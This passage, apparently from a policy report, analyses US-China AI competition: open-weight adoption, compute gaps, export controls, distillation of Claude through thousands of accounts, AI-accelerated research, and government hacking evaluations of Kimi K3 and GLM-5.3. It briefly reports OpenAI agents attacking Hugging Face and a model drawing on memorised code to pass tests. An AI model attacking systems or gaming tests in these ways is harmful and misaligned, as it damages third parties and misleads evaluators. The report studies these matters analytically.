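If a closed American model can match DeepSeek's price, some customers must have other reasons for choosing DeepSeek. The Open Source Initiative says users of open models can inspect and modify them, keep data private and decide how the models run. Mozilla describes the appeal as being "owners, not renters". A business that holds the weights can keep using them if the developer raises its prices, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt. Governments can also interrupt a hosted service, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. African developers may have little influence over companies in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes their choice as a practical matter of "affordability, access, and agency".

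Companies that run their own copy of an open model gain control but take on more work. Developers in SlashData's survey struggled to deploy open models, scale them to more users and maintain them. A small company without specialists may find it easier to rent a model, even at a higher price. Many customers who use open models through OpenRouter are also renting, so they get the low price but not the privacy or security of having their own copy.

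The advantages of control apply equally to American open-weight models. Customers have often preferred Chinese ones because they were better and came in more sizes. Qwen's third generation alone included 66 models, some small enough to run on modest hardware. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one. If so, a good American release could win users back quickly. Amazon's Ergo is too new to show whether this will happen.

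Licences also affect which models people choose. Lambert and Brand attribute much of the earlier success of Meta's Llama 3 to a permissive licence and a range of sizes, and Chinese developers later offered both. But Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which disclosed enough about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Users therefore cannot fully check how the developers made these models.

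Better performance in local languages increases the use of AI, but the best evidence concerns American models. Microsoft reports that use of ChatGPT surged in South Korea after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. In Japan, use rose as accuracy on a Japanese version of a general knowledge test improved from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Open weights can also improve performance in neglected languages, because local developers can train a model on their own texts without its maker's permission. That helps explain why Qwen appeals to developers as a starting point, but it does not show that Chinese models are better in most languages.

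### What China earns from free weights

A Chinese developer receives nothing when an American company downloads its weights and runs them on American servers. The server's owner earns the hosting fee, and the company that uses the model keeps whatever it saves. Developers can still charge for their own hosted service, but any other host can offer the same model, which holds the price down. Osaji (2026) observes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that this makes downloadable models harder to earn money from.

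Competition within China reduces profits further. Gul describes dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including phone makers and food delivery companies. CSIS sees a pattern in other industries that Beijing has supported, in which the state subsidises a whole sector, companies compete fiercely, and China becomes the preferred supplier in poorer countries while its companies earn less. Total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. China's AI developers may likewise gain users worldwide without earning much from them.

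The House committees believe that China is forgoing immediate profit on its free models and will benefit later through higher prices or political influence. They report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they can sustain with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning making it hard for customers to leave.

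That return depends on customers staying. Those on OpenRouter seem ready to leave within weeks. The House committees are right that other customers are less mobile, since it can take months to replace a model that a company has adapted and built into its products. But that work has a limited cost, and a supplier that raised its prices by more than that would lose the customer. Chinese companies could keep customers for longer if they also sold the servers, chips and surrounding software. Download counts don't measure such sales.

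Chinese developers have a large share of use in the parts of the market that outsiders can measure, but a much smaller share of the money. So far, the figures do not support the fear that China will capture most of the profits from AI.

### The turn towards closed releases

Chinese developers have started looking for ways to charge. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for at least eight days before publishing the weights. A developer could extend that delay to several months, or never publish its best model. The committees also report that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

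Closing a model would let its developer keep the hosting income that now goes to others, but it would remove one of the main reasons to choose the model. A foreign bank that wanted to run its own copy would have to use an older Chinese model or an open American one such as Ergo or gpt-oss. A bank willing to rent could compare Chinese and American services directly, and might be more reluctant to send its data to a Chinese company than to an American one. Chinese developers would probably have fewer users but earn more from each.

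Neither the developers nor Beijing could disable copies already downloaded, but users would miss future improvements and gradually fall further behind. If a developer delayed its weights by six months, customers running their own copies would be about six months further behind than they are today. That might not matter for answering routine emails, but it could be serious for a software company whose competitors used the latest models. Beijing's influence over existing users would come from their desire for the next version, and would be weakest where another country offered a good substitute.

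If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the economic case for winning the race would also be stronger, because Americans could no longer count on downloading a Chinese model that was better than their own. As of early December 2026, though, Chinese models were not better, and Moonshot was still releasing its best model for download.

### Why market share says little about military power

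An army needs only one copy of a good model, so China's armed forces could use Qwen just as easily if nobody abroad had ever downloaded it. They could also download an American open-weight model, which would add to America's total on Hugging Face. Most military copies would be private and so would not appear in any measure of adoption.

The most popular models are also the wrong ones to examine for signs of a military breakthrough. Many downloads are of Qwen models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and several of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter are cheap "Flash" versions built for routine work. A secret system for finding submarines or planning cyberattacks could have a few dozen users and no market share, yet be far more dangerous.

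Wide use could still affect security indirectly. Customer revenue can pay for research and chips, although Chinese developers have earned little so far. Governments that depend on Chinese services may become reluctant to oppose Beijing, and companies may be exposed to flaws in the models they install. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats national security as one part of a broader contest for influence over how the world builds and uses AI. To measure that influence, a government would need to know which ministries and power companies rely on Chinese models, who runs the servers and how quickly they could switch. Public figures on downloads, tokens and revenue don't include this information.

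## Whether the gap will last

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier since 2023 while using far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively attributes the steady lag to a gap in compute that has not changed much either. If so, the lag will depend mainly on China's supply of chips. But it could also change if Chinese companies learned to do more with each chip, or if American companies used their better models to speed up research.

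### The compute gap

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary because they compare different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one between the two countries, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. Smaller Chinese companies are much further behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

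In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He was most concerned about research, because serving customers already took up most of Chinese companies' compute, while OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into the next generation of models. Developers spend more compute on experiments than on the final training of a model, so a company that is short of compute can test fewer ideas.

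American developers also have more revenue to spend on chips. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that put yearly revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese developers earned about $10.5 billion combined.

The gap in training compute between the two countries was already widening before 2025. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year for models from elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio of non-Chinese to Chinese training compute would rise by about two-thirds every year. The data end in January 2025. In its later essay, Epoch found that the gap had grown, though not dramatically.

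Speakers at the Beijing conference said there was less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, because Chinese companies had come from behind in electric vehicles. But he agreed that China needed better chips.

### How chips still reach Chinese developers

Export controls limit what China can buy and bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Companies have found ways round both restrictions. Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that smugglers had probably brought tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips into China in 2024. About a million chips, mostly weakened versions, arrived legally that year. They also cited an estimate that TSMC had made more than 2 million chips for Huawei,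 China's main AI chip designer, which ordered them through shell companies. TSMC says it has obeyed the rules. Smuggling may have grown since. The projections Alexander cited for 2026 imply that smuggling would roughly triple the compute China added that year.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of supplying Chinese customers this way. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. On 23 November, after those reports, the department put Megaspeed and six other South East Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

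A rule against such renting had taken effect four days earlier. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

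The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that would help little in training one very large model.

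Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, if they file monthly reports, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also repealed most of an unenforced Biden-era regulation that would have set chip limits worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights.

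The effect of a licence requirement depends on how many licences the government grants. Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under the looser one, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington would shut down smuggling and unlicensed renting and stop the sales of Nvidia's H200 chips that it now permits. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

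| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The size of the gap in 2030 will depend about as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Strict controls with fast Chinese production would give the same fivefold gap as loose controls with slow production. Rhodium expects the controls to end up between strict and loose, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

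### Huawei's chips

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about a third of the raw speed of Nvidia's B200 and less than half its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have matched the raw speed of only about 134,000 B200s.

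Manufacturing was a bigger problem than design. The Chinese company SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips, and fewer than half of the chips it produced reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC therefore had to make at least 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. Huawei's software was also less reliable than Nvidia's and crashed often. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, developers trained more than 90% on Western chips.

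Some Chinese companies run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. This eases the shortage Lin described, because serving customers with Huawei chips frees better chips for research. Huawei can therefore help China keep up before its chips are good enough to train a frontier model.

Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade unless the controls eroded or it solved several technical problems in record time. Huawei has had more than a year to improve since then. In April 2026 Epoch AI still thought the gap in AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run.

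### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a follower save compute. A developer can teach a model to solve hard problems by rewarding its successful attempts, but most early attempts fail and every attempt uses compute. A stronger model can supply the follower with successful attempts from the start. In software, according to 祁, the finished code may be worth less than the record of how the model read the program, found the fault, tested a repair and tried again. The follower trains on many such records and learns to work the same way.

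A model trained on another model's answers is usually weaker than the original, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on AIME, a maths competition. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published that October, reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP dates the disclosure to June, while 祁 writes of a larger follow-up in September. Beijing has rejected Anthropic's accusations, and 祁 notes that the companies have not publicly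 confirmed all the details.

Epoch AI calculated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Lambert, the open-model developer at Ai2, thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But he argued that a model needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well in many settings, so its developer still needs much of the compute that distillation might seem to save. Epoch guessed that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its compute, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

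Anthropic's figures do not show a simple link between copying and success. SCSP lists more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have made the models that most alarmed Americans. The comparison is rough, because the figures are minimums for different periods and the companies may also have used other American models. SCSP wants tougher action against distillation but warns that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of good Chinese engineering.

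Better evidence of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation may come soon. According to 祁, Anthropic and OpenAI are doing more to stop outsiders from collecting their models' reasoning on a large scale. If these defences work and distillation has been important, Chinese progress should slow in 2027. If the defences work and Chinese companies still keep pace, they were probably relying on distillation less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

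### Doing more with less compute

Chinese companies have also invented ways to save compute. As a language model writes, it stores data about all the earlier text, and in long documents this takes up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the stored data, so a chip can handle longer texts or more users at once.

Another DeepSeek method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing power needed for practice. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two answers above the average more likely and the six below it less likely. An older method needed a second model to predict how well each answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

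Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek also benefited from coming second, since OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

Savings like these narrow the gap only if the leaders don't adopt them too. DeepSeek published both methods, so American companies can use them. If each side then gets twice as much from every chip, a tenfold advantage in compute is still tenfold. 祁 believes American companies have been adopting Chinese efficiency methods, and points out that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on the cost of completing a task as well as on ability. That threatens the main selling point of Chinese models.

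Followers also copy ideas, but copying takes time. Academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. If Chinese developers mostly copy, they will stay at least a few months behind, however well they do it. To overtake the Americans, they would need inventions that American companies could not quickly adopt.

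### AI that helps to build AI

A lead might also grow by itself if better models speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

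METR's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

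*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

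If American models were seven months ahead and started to improve 1.9 times as fast, while Chinese models continued at the old pace, the measured lag would not change for the first seven months. During that time, Chinese models would still be passing levels that American ones reached before they sped up. The lag would then grow by almost half a month every month, reaching about nine months after one year and 15 months after two. The score gap would start to widen at once.

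If Chinese progress had stayed at its old pace since October 2025, a seven-month lag would have grown to about ten months by December 2026, but the published estimates do not show this. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, Chinese open-weight models were closer to the frontier at their release in 2026 than R1 had been in January 2025. Chinese companies have therefore probably sped up as well, perhaps by using AI in their own research or by distilling better American models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the American industry as a whole. The score gap on Artificial Analysis' index did widen in November, but one month of new releases is too little to establish a trend.

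Future models could have a larger effect. In September 2026, before METR's report, Lambert interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain was struck that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month, which suggested they found it very useful. But he did not consider this strong evidence that AI research would take off within six months.

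Rhodium Group describes a similar dispute over policy. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can build its successors without human help. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls regard AI-assisted research as a normal step in the technology's development, and argue that such controls would make China self-reliant sooner. Compute matters in both accounts because AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with more chips can run more of these systems.

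### Models the public has not seen

At the Beijing conference in January, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, warned that the success of Chinese open models could mislead people. He thought the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one in August, as soon as it is ready. The Chinese company will appear to be four months behind when it is actually seven months behind.

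METR's work gives Tang's argument some support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is much harder to dispute when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's estimate, which adds the most recent internal models, is 1.9.

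Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so public comparisons understate the American lead only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. Nobody outside the companies can measure the difference in delay. A company that keeps its best model private gives up sales, but it can still use the model for research, and competitors cannot distil it because they cannot query it.

### If American companies slowed down

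Every lag described so far comes from a period when American companies were developing models as fast as they could. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese progress into domestic ones (China's own compute, researchers and data) and American ones (including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research).

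How long the American lead lasts depends heavily on how much Chinese progress is homegrown and how much comes from American sources. Suppose that American models are eight months ahead and American companies halve their pace. If Chinese progress is entirely homegrown, it continues at full speed and China draws level after 16 months. If half of it comes from American sources and Washington cuts them off, Chinese companies slow to the same pace as American ones and do not catch up. Tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation, because its effect may be large and American companies could take steps against it.

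Parrack is optimistic about a slowdown because of the American advantage in compute. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute lets a leading American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally good. (The match with METR's figure is a coincidence.) On this estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. But if American companies have been researching nearly twice as fast, Chinese companies should have fallen steadily further behind. They have not, which suggests that they either gain a lot from American work or use their compute better than Parrack assumes.

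His estimate can be used to test a recent proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for auditors to check how AI companies use their compute, and suggests that companies use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company currently uses 64% for this. By the square-root rule, the cut would roughly halve its research speed. If a Chinese company with 3.5 times less compute kept using 64%, an American company under the limit would do research about 10% more slowly, and its lead would gradually shrink. A limit of about 18% would make their research speeds equal. Chinese companies that need most of their chips to serve customers could not use 64% for research, which would make the slowdown safer for the United States.

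Larsen and Dean estimate that their limit, if it began in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. Parrack thinks a slower pace might cause less delay than it seems to, because safety failures also cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

A company can still use the compute it takes away from research to serve customers or run AI for the government. If China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research, the United States could match that research with half a unit of its nine. It would have 8.5 units left to run AI, and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one.

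Parrack also considers how the argument might fail. Export controls could collapse during the slowdown, or Beijing could pool its developers' compute while American companies kept theirs separate, in which case the 3.5-fold advantage would no longer apply. China could also take much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and Parrack does not think American companies are on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. He would use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve their security.

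## What the security evidence shows

The security case for leading in AI depends on how soldiers, spies or hackers could use an advantage of a few months. Hacking tests give the best public evidence of one such use, exploiting software flaws. There is less public evidence about weapons and planning because armed forces keep most of it secret. Tests of Chinese models for bias and poor security are relevant to the separate argument that depending on China is dangerous.

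### How well Kimi K3 could hack

In July 2026, the British and American testing bodies jointly examined Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of them, ExploitBench, from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and is scored on how much control the exploit gives an attacker. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

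The gap was widest for the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The top American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. This result rules out a success rate close to that of the American models, but Kimi might still succeed occasionally. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41 tasks.

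The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the top American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had finished it in six or seven out of ten.

One success in ten is still a concern because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88%. On a real network, though, the failures might alert the defenders. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, so Kimi's true chance of finishing could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

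The testers called their work preliminary. Because of how Kimi was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended business systems without help once someone had given it a way in, but the test does not show that it could break into a well-guarded bank.

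The comparison also measures what the models can do, which may differ from what a criminal could get them to do. The testers switched off the American developers' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack in the tests with its own safeguards on. For someone without special access, the American models' lead in providing useful hacking help was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. The same filters may explain part of Kimi's weakness, if it learned from Claude's public answers, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested.

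### GLM-5.3 and the lag in hacking skill

Before Kimi's weights came out, UK AISI had found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep track of a long task.

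Chinese models have done better in some private tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Its predecessor, GLM 5.1, beat Opus 4.6 on ten unpublished scenarios, including one based on a flaw at a large American bank, according to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. Ten scenarios are a small sample, and finding a flaw is a different task from building a complete attack, where the American lead was largest in July 2026.

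UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, came close to doing so. Zhipu announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

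*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them.

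Anthropic competes with Zhipu and campaigns for tighter controls on China, but government testers reached conclusions compatible with its own. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

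The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test of finding flaws in public code, Irregular found that the model had drawn on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Closed models do this too, so it may inflate scores on both sides. But memory cannot explain everything GLM-5.3 has done. Vonk recounts that it spent a day on a popular browser, with less than an hour of an Anthropic researcher's attention, and found several previously unknown flaws.

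The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cyber security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The evidence shows that China had not caught up, but that the same lag of about half a year had become more dangerous. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3's weights about five months later. Barry, who combined many hacking tests into one index, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78%, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. The lag mattered less in 2025 because the leading and trailing models were both poor at building complete attacks, but by September 2026 anyone could download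 a model that was good at it.

### What defenders can do in five months

The lead gives defenders time to use the best models while most attackers cannot. To use that time, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open-weight model came out. This is the clearest evidence that a lead of a few months can improve security.

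After a flaw is found, someone must write and test a repair, and then every organisation that uses the software must install it. An organisation that updates its systems every three months has one or two chances to install the repair during a lag of four to seven months. If it misses one, attackers may have the new models before it has the repair. Operators of power stations and factories may be unable to install repairs for years, so they need other protection, such as keeping their control systems off the internet. UK AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get basic security right and to use AI for defence.

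The head start also goes only to organisations that the developer gives access to the model. A small hospital outside Anthropic's programme doesn't benefit until its software suppliers send it the patches. Sharing a powerful model more widely would help more defenders, but it would also increase the risk of an attacker getting access.

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attacker succeeded without the most capable open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3. A wider American lead at the frontier would have helped the banks only if it had prompted them to fix their weaknesses sooner.

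Open-weight models also help defenders, because a security team can keep its data private. They are also cheap. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on tasks that both solved every time, and estimated that each task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. When agents from the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another American company, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

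The hacking tests therefore support a limited version of the case for leading. A lead of about five months gives defenders time to fix software they can update quickly, if the leading developer shares its model with them. It also gives a government's own hackers an advantage for a similar period. But defenders need a lead over the best model attackers can get, whoever made it. If an American company published the weights of a model as capable as GLM-5.3, the defenders' lead would end in the same way.

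### How armed forces use AI

The American military's best-known AI system is Maven. It began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video, and now puts satellite images, sensor readings and reports on one map and helps officers choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. The corps believed that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Part of that reduction must come from two decades of better computers and communications. Probasco credited the rest largely to frequent exercises and to engineers who worked beside the soldiers and kept changing the software.

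Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, or around 30% in snow. Maven was still useful because it could search far more images than people could and pass the likely ones to an analyst. In February 2024, American officers used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. They told Bloomberg that software for recommending the order of attack or the best weapon often did worse than people.

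Those results mostly concern image recognition. Language models came later. An agreement in November 2024, for example, let American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude on Palantir's software. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website, GenAI.mil, that offered Google's Gemini to about 3 million staff for work such as research and drafting documents. Widespread access is evidence of adoption, but it does not show that the armed forces fight better.

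Chinese military researchers have often worked with models that anyone can download. In 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, an experimental tool for military intelligence. Researchers had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model that was already well behind the frontier. Two of the institutions involved were part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

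DeepSeek later became the PLA's favourite. Reuters reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek appeared in a dozen of the PLA procurement notices it had seen that year, and Alibaba's Qwen in only one. The state arms maker Norinco had advertised a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. These purchase requests, advertisements and researchers' claims show what Chinese officers and companies want from AI, but not what units can do with it in battle.

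The House Select Committee on China argues in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants its own chips and models partly "to strengthen its military". In testimony to that committee, Mahmood (2026) cited a Washington Post report that Chinese companies were selling intelligence "exposing" American forces during the war with Iran. That report is a good reason to worry about Chinese military intelligence, but it does not show how much the quality of any language model contributed to the intelligence being sold.

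So far, the public record fits Mitre's argument that adopting a technology matters more than having it first. Maven became useful through years of exercises with mediocre models, and PLA researchers thought an old, free model was worth adapting. A force that took six months to approve a new model for its classified networks would lose a six-month lead before any soldier benefited. For sorting images, summarising reports and drafting plans, data quality and staff training probably matter more than the last few months of progress in models.

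This evidence comes from tasks that ordinary models can already do, against opponents with weaker technology. It offers little insight into a war between two countries that both use AI heavily, and even less into a model that could plan a campaign better than any general. Anthropic may be right that some upgrades, such as better coordination of drones already in service, could reach the field in weeks. The case for having the newest model remains strongest in hacking, which needs no new hardware or retraining.

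### Security flaws and political bias

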